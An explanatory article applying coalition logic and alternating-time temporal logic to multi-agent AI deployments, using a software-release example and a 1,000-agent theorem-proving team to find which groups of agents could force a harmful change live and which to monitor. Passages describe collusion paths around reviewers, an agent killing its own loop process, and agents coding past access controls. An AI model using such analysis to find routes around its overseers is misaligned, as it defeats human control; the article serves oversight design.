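# Which groups of AI agents can bring about or block an outcome, and which of them to monitor

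## What it means for a group of agents to be able to force an outcome

Logics of strategic ability are formal languages for stating what groups of agents can bring about when they act in the same system. Computer scientists and logicians developed the two best known, coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), around 2000, with voting procedures and interacting software components in mind. They can also describe systems in which several AI agents work on a shared task.

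The operators of such a system want to prevent one outcome but cannot watch every agent. Some groups of agents may be able to produce the outcome on their own, others may be able to stop it, and many can probably do neither. Operators who know which groups are which can decide where to focus their monitoring. A coalition can force an outcome if its members have a way of acting together that secures the outcome whatever all the other agents do. Both logics are about this kind of power. A group that gets its way only when everyone else happens to cooperate has much less power.

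### The system as a game

An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a language model with access to tools, a script or a person. In *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga (2015) reviews the features usually ascribed to agents, such as autonomy and rationality, and concludes that the only essential and commonly accepted one is that an agent acts. A coalition is any set of agents whose combined power we want to work out. Its members need not have agreed to act together.

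A state is a description of the whole system at one moment, in as much detail as the analysis requires. In every state, each agent has at least one available action, and all agents choose at the same time. A joint action is a list of these choices, one per agent. A concurrent game model consists of the agents, the states, the actions available to each agent in each state, labels for the basic facts that hold in each state, and a transition function, which maps a state and a joint action to exactly one next state.

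The next state depends on every agent's choice so that the model determines what happens when agents act at the same moment. A simpler model would give each agent its own map of the states it can bring about. But Pauly (2002) points out in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* that if agent 1 can act to reach one state and agent 2 can act to reach another, the two maps leave open what happens when both act at once.

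One example of such a model is a small software-release system with five agents. The writer W submits code changes, the reviewers R1 and R2 approve or reject them, the deployer D puts approved changes into service, and the rollback agent B can withdraw a change already in service. The system has four states and starts in idle.

| State | Who has a choice | Choice | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | W | submit a change | pending |
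| | | wait | idle |
| pending | R1 and R2, at the same time | at least one approves | approved |
| | | both reject | idle |
| approved | D | deploy | live |
| | | refuse | idle |
| live | B | leave the change in service | live |
| | | roll it back | idle |

An agent with nothing to decide in a state can only wait there. A refusal always returns the system to idle, but one reviewer's rejection counts as a refusal only if the other reviewer also rejects. The unwanted outcome is a harmful change being live. To keep the model at four states, we assume that every change W submits is harmful, so the label "live" holds exactly when a harmful change is in service.

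The model has only ten transitions, counting one for each joint action in each state: two in idle, four in pending, two in approved and two in live. Three of the four in pending lead to approved. The five agents can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty coalition and the coalition of all five.

### Forcing in one step

Coalition logic covers a single round of choices. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, took the underlying notion from social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, and built a logic around it. The formula [A]p means that coalition A can force p in the next state. It is true in a state s under the following condition:

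there is a joint action of A such that, for every joint action of the agents outside A, p holds in the state that results from s.

A group can force an outcome if there is a joint choice of actions that produces it for every choice the others might make. It is not enough that for every choice the others might make, there is a reply that produces the outcome. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, illustrates the difference with a game in which three players choose simultaneously. Player 1 picks the top or bottom row of a table, player 2 picks the left, middle or right column, and player 3 picks which of two tables is in use. If player 1 picks the top row, the middle column gives a certain outcome, s2, in both tables. If player 1 picks the bottom row, the left column gives s2 in both tables. Player 2 therefore has a reply that gives s2 whatever the others do, but cannot force s2, because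 player 2 must choose without seeing the row and no single column gives s2 in every case. Players 1 and 2 together can force s2, for example by agreeing on the bottom row and the left column, which give s2 whichever table player 3 picks.

Being able to force an outcome takes more than having a reply to every move, because a group may have to act without seeing the move it needs to answer. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), describe a program that controls one on-off variable, x, and an environment that controls another, y. In one version, the environment sets y at each step independently of what the program does to x in that step. In another, it can make the new value of y depend on the new value of x. The same sequences of states are possible in both versions, but the environment can guarantee that x and y are always equal only in the second. A complete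 list of everything that could happen in a system is therefore not enough to work out who can force what.

A few general laws follow from the definition. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, lists them in the form of axioms:

- Every coalition can force whatever is bound to be true anyway.
- No coalition can force a contradiction.
- If two coalitions have no member in common, and one can force p while the other can force q, then together they can force both p and q.
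- If p is possible at all in the next state, the coalition of all agents can force it.

The third law, superadditivity, has two consequences that matter for oversight. First, a coalition never loses power by gaining members. The new members can always force a trivial outcome, so by superadditivity the larger coalition can force that together with whatever the old members could force. It therefore makes sense to look for the smallest coalitions that can force an outcome, since every larger coalition containing one of them can force it too. Second, two coalitions with no members in common can never force opposite outcomes, because together they could then force a contradiction.

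When A cannot force p, the others have a counter-move to every joint action of A, but the right counter-move may depend on which action A takes. As Wang stresses, it does not follow that the others have a single joint action that secures the opposite of p whatever A does. The analysis of blocking depends on this distinction.

### Forcing over time

A harmful change takes several steps to go live, so a one-step logic such as coalition logic is not enough for the release system. ATL adds time, so it can describe what a group can force over several steps. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2022) describes ATL as an extension of coalition logic, although the two appeared independently and for different purposes. Pauly developed coalition logic to analyse social procedures such as voting, while Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman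 developed ATL to check software and published a first version in 1997.

Engineers already had temporal logics such as computation tree logic (CTL), which can state that a condition holds on every possible run of a system, or on at least one. This suits a closed system, whose behaviour depends on nothing outside it, but works less well when separate components make their own choices. Alur and colleagues give the example of a shared-memory protocol for a multiprocessor machine, where no processor should ever be permanently locked out of a memory cell. The engineers who verified the protocol had expressed this in CTL as the condition that there is always a run in which the processor eventually gets to read and write. But such a run might depend on the help of all the other processors. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the condition is that the processor can secure its access no matter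 what the others do.

In ATL, the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is read "coalition A can force". The condition that follows the operator describes the whole future course of the system, so A needs a strategy to force it. An agent's strategy is a rule that tells it which action to take in each situation it can meet, and a joint strategy of A contains one such rule for each member. Once the members follow their rules, some infinite sequences of states remain possible, depending on what the other agents do. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ followed by a condition is true if some joint strategy of A makes the condition hold on all of those sequences. The condition must therefore hold whether the other agents follow a plan, act at random or change their minds at every step.

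Four temporal operators go with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X p | A can force p to hold in the next state. |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p | A can force p to hold at some time, now or later. |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p | A can force p to hold now and at every later time. |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ p U q | A can force q to hold at some time, now or later, with p holding at every moment before that. |

X stands for "next" and U for "until". The formula with X has the same meaning as Pauly's [A]p, so coalition logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X. F p describes an achievement, and it is true even if p holds for only one moment. G p describes maintenance.

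Jamroga gives an example with two robots and a carriage on a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. At each step, each robot can push or wait. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves one place clockwise, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, it moves one place the other way. If both push or both wait, it stays where it is. Suppose the carriage is at position 0. Robot 1 cannot force it to reach position 1 or 2, because robot 2 might always make the same choice at the same moment, and the carriage would never move. Nor can robot 1 force it to stay at 0 for even one step, since robot 2 might do the opposite. But robot 1 can force the carriage never to reach position 1, by waiting whenever it is at 0 and pushing whenever it is at 2. In symbols, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬pos1 is true, where ¬ means "not". The two robots together can bring the carriage to any position.

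The strategy that keeps the carriage away from position 1 depends only on the carriage's current position. In general, a strategy may also depend on everything that has happened so far, but Jamroga shows that for formulas of the four patterns in the table, a coalition that can force the condition with memory can also force it without. In the release system, each agent has a real choice in only one state, and there it has two actions. A memoryless strategy for W is therefore a choice between submitting and not submitting, and one for D is a choice between deploying and refusing. The definition assumes that every agent always knows the current state; agents with limited knowledge may have fewer usable strategies.

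ATL formulas can also contain one another. Alur and colleagues use a railway crossing as an illustration, with a train and a gate controller as the two agents. One of their formulas is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ((out_of_gate ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G out_of_gate).

Here ∅ is the empty coalition, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". An empty coalition has no choices, so it can force only what happens on every possible run. The formula therefore means that at all times, whatever anyone does, if the train is outside the gate and has no permission to enter, the controller can keep it outside forever. A companion formula means that the controller can never force a train that is outside to enter, since the train can always choose to stay outside.

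Three formulas of the same sort, all evaluated in the state idle, express questions that the operators of the release system might have.

1. ⟨⟨W, R1, D⟩⟩ F live. The writer, the first reviewer and the deployer can force a harmful change to be live at some time, whatever R2 and B do.
2. ⟨⟨R1, R2⟩⟩ G ¬live. The two reviewers can force that no harmful change is ever live, whatever W, D and B do.
3. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G (live → ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ X ¬live). At all times, if a harmful change is live, the rollback agent can force it out of service in the next step.

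Each formula is either true or false of the model. Alur and colleagues give an algorithm that determines which, in time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula.

### Ability is not intention

A concurrent game model does not include the agents' preferences over the outcomes, though a game in game theory normally does. Pauly omits them and notes that the result is, strictly speaking, only a "game form". Jamroga also omits them, to concentrate on what players have the power to enforce.

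The prisoner's dilemma shows that a group may be able to force an outcome that its members would not be expected to choose. In Jamroga's version, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives 3, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. The pair can force the outcome in which both receive 3, since both can choose to cooperate. But each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so a game theorist would expect both to defect. The formula stating that the pair can force mutual cooperation is still true, because it describes what they are able to do, whether or not they will do it.

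This separation is attractive for oversight because an AI agent's aims are hard to establish, whereas the actions open to it depend largely on permissions and workflow design, which operators can inspect. Wang argues that safety-critical systems need statements about what agents cannot bring about, as well as what they are instructed or disposed not to do. On this view, people can trust a containment mechanism because the system inside it cannot get around it. In the release system, taking away D's deployment credentials changes the model of what the agents can do, whereas extra training that makes D more cautious changes only what D is likely to do.

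Enqvist and Goranko call the perspective of both logics "somewhat extreme", because it treats all agents outside the coalition as adversaries or as an environment that behaves at random, while real interactions mix cooperation with competition. Their own logic lets several coalitions pursue different goals under one overall plan. For someone choosing which agents to monitor, the extreme perspective can both overstate and understate the risk. Under it, a coalition counts as able to force a harmful release even if its members would never work together. It also leaves out harm caused by carelessness. If W submits a harmful change, both reviewers approve it carelessly and D deploys it out of habit, the change goes live even though W had no power to force any of this.

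Forcing is therefore one of several ways an agent can contribute to an outcome. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (2026) also expresses what an agent enables and what it determines, though so far only for individual agents. Defining the same notions for coalitions is straightforward, but the proof that the logic is complete and decidable relies on a theorem that nobody has yet extended from single agents to groups.

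## Describing a real AI system as a game

The release system's agents, states and transitions were already defined. For a real deployment of language-model agents, the modeller has to work these out from tool lists, access rights, prompts and code. This involves listing the agents, identifying each one's actions from its tools and permissions, choosing the states that matter, deciding which agents move simultaneously and which take turns, and writing the outcome as a formula. If the model is wrong, an algorithm can determine exactly which coalitions can force an outcome in it and still give the wrong answer about the deployment.

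One real case is a team of 1,000 agents, described by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). The agents all ran an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, and in 28.7 hours they wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. One agent led and 999 helped. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove but did not tell them how to work together. Within ten minutes the lead agent had set up five tables in a shared database for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. Each helper had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the code repository, and could push finished work to a shared main branch.

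### Agents and their actions

Only things that make choices count as agents. The Lean checker accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, so it belongs in the transition function, along with the database and the repository. People who can step in also count as agents. For example, Anthropic notes that staff occasionally commented on the priorities of an earlier team of Claude agents, which had proved the same theorem in an eleven-day run that began in early August 2026.

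| Part of the system | Place in the model | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | agent | assign statements, postpone them, move helpers between them |
| Each of the 999 helpers | agent | take a subtask, create subtasks, write a proof, push to the main branch |
| Anthropic staff | agent | comment on priorities, stay silent |
| Lean, database, repository | transition function | none |

If the modeller leaves an agent out, the analysis misses every coalition that needs that agent. The model also contains a hidden assumption about what the missing agent does. For example, if the modeller of the release system forgot the rollback agent B and assumed that a live change stays live, no coalition would seem able to take a harmful change out of service, although B can do so alone.

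An agent's list of actions should include everything it can do, even what its instructions forbid. *A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju, 2024) counts an action as available if it has a possible result, even if the agents do not know about it, do not want to take it or would break a law by taking it. A prompt that tells a helper never to touch another helper's files therefore does not remove that action from the list, but a file permission that blocks access does.

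An agent with access to a command line has a very long list of possible actions. Anthropic's engineering blog describes a script that runs Claude in an endless loop and skips all permission prompts. The engineer meant to leave the agent no way to stop, but in one run the agent accidentally killed the process it was running in, which ended the loop. With tools this broad, the modeller has to group commands by their effect, such as "change the main branch" or "end another agent's process".

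A model of the system that omits a permission can miss a forcing coalition. Suppose reviewer R1's credentials in the release system also allow it to deploy. W and R1 can then put a harmful change live without D, because W can submit it and R1 can approve and deploy it. A modeller who relied on job titles would conclude that W and R1 need D.

Habits can mislead a modeller in the same way. In the Fermat team, the lead first divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 helpers, but the helpers later began to create subtasks and take them without waiting for instructions. A modeller who watched only the first half hour might have concluded that no helper could start work without the lead.

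Software can do part of this work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a program that extracts a workflow graph from systems built with any of four common agent frameworks. Of the 18 workflows its developers checked, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent failed a policy on human approval. But AgentProof needs a workflow fixed in advance, and the Fermat team made up its own as it went along. At one point about 750 helpers were working on a single statement, which they had split into 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. For a team like this, permissions are a steadier basis for a model than the workflow.

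### States

Two situations need separate states if they differ in whether the outcome holds or in what anyone can bring about from there. If the modeller of the release system merged "pending" with "approved", D could deploy any change W had submitted, and W and D would seem to need no reviewer.

Too much detail makes the model unusable. If each of the 2,418 subtasks is either open or proved, there are up to 2^2418 combinations. If 1,000 agents each have two actions in a single state, that state has 2^1000 joint actions, or about 10^301. Even one such state is a problem because the running time of the ATL algorithm grows with the number of transitions. The verified systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

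The modeller can simplify the game by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the outcome. For example, if the question is whether someone can break the main branch, it may not matter which subtasks are finished. The modeller can also count interchangeable agents instead of tracking each one. If all 999 helpers have the same permissions and the next state depends only on how many of them push, there are 1,000 cases to consider (0 to 999 helpers pushing) instead of 2^999.

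### Who moves at once and who in turn

Suppose two helpers each pick one of two open tasks, and the desired outcome is that they pick different ones. If they choose at the same moment, neither can force this outcome alone, because the other might pick the same task. If helper 2 chooses after seeing helper 1's choice, helper 2 can force it. So a modeller who assumes the helpers take turns, when they actually choose at the same moment, will wrongly conclude that helper 2 can force the outcome, because helper 2 sees helper 1's choice in the model but not in the real system.

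A shared task table can create a real turn order, provided the database assigns each task to one helper and shows the next helper that it is taken. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose coordination platform was used for the earlier, eleven-day proof, reports that early attempts without a shared structure failed because agents lost track of the state of the work and duplicated work.

The order of pushing and checking also matters. Any single helper can break the main branch with a faulty proof if Lean checks proofs only after they are pushed, but not if a proof has to pass the check before it can enter the branch.

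Agents that negotiate by message may have a turn order built into their protocol. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) specifies negotiations over A2A, an agent communication protocol introduced by Google, as a set of message types (offer, counter-offer, accept, reject, disclose) with turns and a rule for ending. The message types are then the actions in the game. But A2A itself defines only how agents find one another and how messages are sent, so the turn order belongs in the model only if some software enforces it, for instance by checking each message before delivery.

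Concurrent game models also assume a common clock, which agents on 1,000 separate machines do not have. *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* (Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk, 2020) instead gives each agent its own local states and events. Private events can happen in any order, while a shared event happens only if every agent involved takes part. In the paper's example, the chair of a steering committee can cancel a conference during an epidemic or tell the general chair to proceed. If the conference proceeds, the general chair and the organising chair decide together whether to hold it on site or online.

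This kind of model needs care too. An earlier version by the same researchers counted only runs that go on forever. It left out runs in which the agents got stuck waiting for one another, so some strategies that should have lost counted as winning. It also didn't distinguish an agent that decides which shared event will happen from one that merely goes along with it. Agents that call one another as tools differ in this way, since one sends the request and the other responds.

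### Three assumptions that AI agents can break

Li and Ju examine three assumptions built into concurrent game models and argue that all of them are too strong:

- Seriality: every coalition always has an available joint action.
- Independence: if two coalitions have no member in common, any joint action available to one can go together with any joint action available to the other.
- Determinism: once every agent has chosen, there is exactly one possible next state.

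Seriality fails when a game ends or an agent stops running, as the Claude agent did when it killed its own process. The usual fix is to give a stopped agent a single action, doing nothing. Li and Ju see no real problem with this, and the agents in the release system already wait in the same way. The modeller still has to include the states in which an agent has stopped. Otherwise a coalition may seem to have a power that others could take away by shutting down one of its members.

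A failure of independence is harder to fix. Li and Ju describe a room with one chair and two people. Either person can sit down, but not both at once. AI agents are in the same position when one can lock another out, for example by taking exclusive control of a file or the only deployment slot. Li and Ju therefore define more general models, in which an agent's action is available if it is possible together with at least one choice by the others.

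In the general models, saying that a coalition can force an outcome means that it can do so if nobody else acts first. The first person can ensure that they get the chair, and the second can ensure the opposite by taking it. Superadditivity fails, because two coalitions with no members in common can each have the power to secure opposite outcomes, depending on who gets to act. A coalition still never loses power by gaining members, because any action available to it forms part of some action available to the larger group. It therefore still makes sense to search for minimal forcing coalitions.

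The modeller could keep the standard models by treating the actions as attempts, since two people can always both try to sit. Li and Ju object that every joint action would then be available, making the notion of availability meaningless, and that two attempts would no longer determine a result. The first objection seems weaker for software, where requesting a lock is a separate act from getting it. The second still applies, so the modeller has to decide who or what determines the result when attempts conflict.

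### When copies of a model count as one agent

Copies of one model can fail to act independently even without a lock. Suppose R1 and R2 run the same model with the same prompt, see the same change and always output the model's most likely answer. They will both approve or both reject, so only two of the four joint actions in "pending" can occur. The modeller can replace them with a single reviewer, which leaves four agents and 16 coalitions and reduces the number of transitions from ten to eight.

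The replacement matters most where operators rely on a second opinion. In a stricter release system that required both approvals, one misjudgement would lead both reviewers to approve a harmful change, even though they would look like two separate obstacles to it.

Copies of a model should count as one agent if nothing in the deployment can make them act differently in ways that affect the outcome. They should count separately if they have different permissions, see different inputs or keep separate memories. The 999 Fermat helpers shared a model but worked on different subtasks on separate machines, so each counts as a separate agent.

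Random sampling can also make copies of a model behave differently, and how much seems to depend on the model. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials with each of two models in an auction where bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy. One model did so in every trial. The other usually bid close to its valuation but bid it exactly in only 3.3 percent of trials. Copies of the first model would probably have behaved alike in that auction, but this is weak evidence about tasks with no single best answer.

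When it is unclear whether copies will act alike, it is worth analysing the system both as a single agent and as separate agents. The single-agent version shows the harm that results when all copies make the same mistake. The separate-agent version covers the case where an attacker feeds a malicious input to one copy while the rest behave normally.

### Chance or choice

Determinism fails whenever luck affects the result, as in Li and Ju's example of two players who throw dice at the same moment. A common fix is to add the environment as another agent that picks the result. Li and Ju find this strained in some cases, such as saying that nature did something to break a vase that two people threw out of a window. Because the environment is outside every coalition of AI agents, this fix also means that a coalition can force only the results it can guarantee however bad its luck is.

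A language model samples its output at random, so it may choose different actions in the same situation. Chance may also determine whether the chosen action succeeds, as when an agent writes code to get past an access control.

When the question is what a coalition could do, it is best to assume that its members can follow any strategy, including one they have never followed in tests. Test frequencies are weak grounds for ruling out a strategy. Even the model that bid truthfully all 30 times might deviate in almost one auction in ten, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

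A probability is better suited to whether an attempt succeeds. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk et al., 2025) uses a probabilistic version of ATL in which a state and a joint action determine the probability of each possible next state. A formula such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥0.9 F p means that A has a joint strategy that makes p hold at some time with probability at least 0.9, whatever the other agents do. Kurpiewski and colleagues had telemetry from real flights for their rocket model. Operators of AI agents would need comparable records of how often each kind of attempt succeeds.

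Ordinary ATL applies to such a model if the modeller ignores the probabilities and keeps every transition whose probability is above zero. But this can make a dangerous coalition look harmless. Suppose each deployment in the release system has a one-in-ten chance of failing and returning the system to idle. W, R1 and D can try again after each failure, so a harmful change eventually goes live with probability 1. The model without probabilities still includes a run in which every attempt fails, so ⟨⟨W, R1, D⟩⟩ F live is false.

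### Turning a requirement into a formula

Finally, the outcome must be written as a formula, and an ordinary sentence can often be translated into more than one. For example, "the reviewers can keep harmful changes from ever going live" could mean that each reviewer can do this alone or that they can do it together. Only the second reading is true of the release system, because one reviewer's approval is enough for a change to go live.

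Language models can write these formulas, but they have trouble with this kind of sentence. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had two experts write 1,100 English requirements with their translations into ATL or its more expressive extension ATL\*, and set 218 of these pairs aside for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a few worked examples in its prompt, translated 85.6 percent of the test requirements correctly. A small open model with 7 billion parameters reached 84.4 percent after training on 765 of the pairs, up from 46.3 percent without that training. The gap between the two models is within the margin of error for a test set of this size.

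Thirty-one of the test sentences had two legitimate readings, and a model had to give both. The collection includes the sentence "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", which could mean that each rover can guarantee this alone or that all of them can guarantee it jointly. On the 31 sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 68 percent and the small model 63 percent. The most common error was to give only one reading or to merge the two. Someone who relies on such a translation might therefore check what the whole group can do when the requirement was about each member.

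The scores are estimates. A translation can be right without matching the experts' formula exactly, so Aruta and colleagues had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judge the translations that did not match. It agreed with human experts on 81.8 percent of 598 audited cases. As judge, GPT-5.4 agreed with them on only 56.9 percent, mostly because it rejected harmless changes of name, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged". Aruta and colleagues have also connected their translator to VITAMIN, a program that checks strategic formulas against a model. VITAMIN can reject badly formed formulas but cannot detect a well-formed one that has the wrong meaning.

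Results are much worse for PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Dantas and colleagues report that on the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1 percent of the time but described the intended problem only 24.8 percent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single benchmark in a narrow domain. For linear temporal logic, which describes runs but cannot express who can force them, they cite results between 44.4 and 86.11 percent, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

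The PDDL and ATL scores are not directly comparable because the models, scoring methods and tasks differ. A PDDL problem specifies the objects, starting situation and goal, so writing one is closer to building a game model than to writing a single formula about it. The low scores are a reason for people to check any game model drafted by a language model, because a verifier may find no violation if the draft describes an unsafe system incorrectly.

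Researchers in this field have made little use of strategic logics so far. Two of the studies in the review by Dantas and colleagues verify systems with several agents, but neither uses ATL or any other strategic logic. One uses linear temporal logic on a single combined automaton to check how a planner divides tasks among robots. The other, AgentVerify, places the language model inside one finite-state machine and checks it with CTL. As a result, neither method can determine which agents could force a bad state.

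The review may have missed relevant work. Its main search ended on 29 May 2026, and a repeat search in September found 11 suitable studies that the review had not included. One of these was a translator from English into strategic logic that first appeared in June. Albayaydh and Zhao, who studied negotiation between language-model agents, likewise knew of no work connecting strategic verification to such negotiation.

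## Finding the groups that can bring an outcome about

Coalition A can force a harmful change to go live if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F live is true in the state idle. Alur and colleagues check such formulas with an algorithm that works backwards from the outcome. It starts with the states where the outcome holds, then repeatedly adds every state from which A can force the system into the set in a single step, until there are no more to add. If the final set includes idle, A can force the outcome from there.

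### Working backwards from the outcome

For a coalition A and a set of states T, let Pre(A, T) be the set of states in which A has a joint action that leads into T whatever the other agents do. To find out where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p is true, the algorithm computes a growing series of sets:

T₀ = the states where p holds

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ ∪ Pre(A, Tₖ)

Here ∪ means "together with". The algorithm stops after the first round that adds no states. Every earlier round adds at least one state, so there cannot be more rounds than states.

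The table shows which states join in each round for two coalitions in the release system.

| Round | A = {W, R1, D} | A = {W, D} |
|---|---|---|
| start | live | live |
| 1 | approved | approved |
| 2 | pending | nothing, so the algorithm stops |
| 3 | idle | |

With the coalition {W, R1, D}, the state approved joins the set first because D can deploy. Pending joins next because R1's approval moves the change to approved whatever R2 does, and idle joins last because W can submit. The formula is therefore true in idle. The rounds also give the joint strategy, in which the coalition takes, in each state, the action that brought that state into the set. W submits, R1 approves and D deploys, and the harmful change is live after three steps.

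For the coalition {W, D}, the algorithm adds approved for the same reason, but not pending, because both reviewers are outside the coalition and might both reject. It cannot add idle without pending, so it stops with two states. W and D therefore cannot force the outcome from idle.

From a state that joins in round k, A has a joint action that leads only to states that joined earlier, so A can reach the outcome in at most k steps. If a state never joins, the other agents can answer every joint action of A there so that the system stays outside the collected set. Whatever strategy A follows from such a state, at least one run never reaches the outcome. For W and D, this is the run in which the reviewers reject every change.

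*On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) expresses the procedure as an equation. For F p, the answer is the smallest set Z that consists of the p-states together with Pre(A, Z). It has to be the smallest because the set of all states also satisfies the equation for any coalition, since every action leads to some state. Using that larger set to count idle as a winning state for W and D would be circular, because idle would count on the grounds that it leads to pending, and pending on the grounds that it leads back to idle.

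The algorithm handles p U q in almost the same way, starting from the states where q holds and adding a state only if p holds there. For maintenance, it instead starts with all the states where the condition holds and removes those where A cannot keep it true.

### The minimal forcing coalitions

From the idle state, six of the 32 coalitions can force a harmful change to go live. A forcing coalition needs W, who could otherwise wait forever, and D, who could otherwise refuse every time. It also needs at least one reviewer, since both reviewers could otherwise reject everything. B makes no difference, because F live is true if the change is live at any moment, and B can act only after that. The minimal forcing coalitions are {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D}. Each of the other four contains one of these plus unnecessary members.

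The algorithm finds the answer for every state at once, and the answer changes as a change moves through the system.

| Current state | Minimal forcing coalitions |
|---|---|
| idle | {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D} |
| pending | {R1, D} and {R2, D} |
| approved | {D} |
| live | the empty coalition |

Once a harmful change has been through review, D can deploy it alone. An operator who looked only at the idle state would wrongly conclude that D is harmless on its own.

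A minimal forcing coalition need not be the smallest one. Suppose again that R1's credentials also allow deployment, so either R1 or D can make a change go live. The minimal forcing coalitions from idle are then {W, R1} and {W, R2, D}, because removing any member from either one leaves a group that can't force the outcome. An operator who searched only for the smallest coalition would find {W, R1} and miss {W, R2, D}.

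### Adding members and combining groups

Superadditivity implies that a coalition never loses power by gaining members. This holds for strategies over time as well as for single steps, since the original members can keep to their strategy whatever the new ones do. A coalition can therefore force an outcome exactly when it contains a minimal forcing coalition, so the minimal coalitions determine all the others.

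In the model, joining a coalition means following its joint strategy. In practice, an extra colleague can easily ruin a plan by refusing to go along with it, but such a colleague would count as an agent outside the coalition.

The same law implies that if a coalition cannot force an outcome, no part of it can. A few well-chosen checks can therefore settle many coalitions. In the release system, five checks settle all 32 coalitions. Two show that {W, R1, D} and {W, R2, D} can force the outcome, and three show that {R1, R2, D, B}, {W, R1, R2, B} and {W, D, B} cannot. Every other coalition either contains one of the first two or is part of one of the other three.

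Coalitions with no member in common can likewise combine guarantees that take several steps. For example, {W, R1, D} can force a harmful change to go live, and B can force any live change out of service in the next step. If both coalitions follow their strategies, the four agents guarantee that a harmful change goes live and is taken out of service one step later.

This can fail if the coalitions share a member, because the two guarantees may require that member to do different things. In the state approved, D can force the next state to be live by deploying or force it to be idle by refusing, but D cannot do both.

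### Agents that are harmless one at a time

No single agent or pair of agents in the release system can force a harmful change to go live from idle, but two groups of three can. An evaluator who tested only each agent alone and all ten pairs would miss both groups. Wang gives the smallest kind of example, in which two agents each choose between actions a and b, and the outcome occurs only if both choose a. Neither agent can force the outcome alone, because the other might choose b, but together they can.

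Alur and colleagues note that if a component can force an outcome in any environment, it can still do so inside a larger system, because the other components become part of its environment. However, the system as a whole may be able to force an outcome even if none of its components can do so alone.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) considers AI agents that pool their tools and skills. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules stating which capabilities together produce which others. In its travel-booking example, an agent can book a flight only once it has both an optimised price and a completed visa check. To find everything a set of capabilities can lead to, an algorithm applies every rule whose preconditions are all present, adds the results to the set and repeats until nothing changes. A set is safe if this process never produces a forbidden capability.

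Checking agents separately can miss an unsafe group, as an example with only three capabilities shows. The capabilities are u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with just u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with just u₂, but together they can reach f. This cannot happen if every rule has a single precondition, because each capability the pair could reach would then be reachable by one of them alone. As with forcing coalitions, there are minimal unsafe sets of capabilities, and a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of these sets.

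Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, to see how common joint preconditions are. At least one step needed several capabilities at once in 42.6 percent of the records (47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench). Spera used an automated rule to identify these steps in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand and agreed well with each other, but the rule may still make systematic errors, and a planned replication on two more benchmarks had no results when the paper appeared. The overall figure is a reason to expect joint preconditions in ordinary agent work, though it doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

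Spera presents the counterexample as the first formal proof of its kind for AI capabilities but acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Logicians knew it from rules with several premises, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain access that no single permission gives. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and the paper states that a provisional patent covers its methods, so the case for them has a commercial interest behind it.

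The capability model is simpler than a concurrent game model because it has no opponents. A group keeps any capability it derives, and nobody outside the group can interfere. This makes the calculation fast, but the model cannot represent B withdrawing a live change or a reviewer whose rejection is final. It is suitable for working out what a group could assemble if left alone, while a game model is needed to work out what the group could achieve against resistance.

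### Searching for coalitions nobody has named

The backward algorithm tests one coalition at a time, but an operator usually doesn't know which coalition to worry about. With n agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions.

*Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, by Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, extends ATL so that a formula can describe a coalition without naming it. A formula in this logic, CATL, can state that some coalition with at most three members can force p, or that some coalition containing agent a but not agent b can. ATL can also express any such statement, as a long list of alternatives with one for each coalition that fits the description. CATL therefore adds no expressive power, but its formulas can be exponentially shorter.

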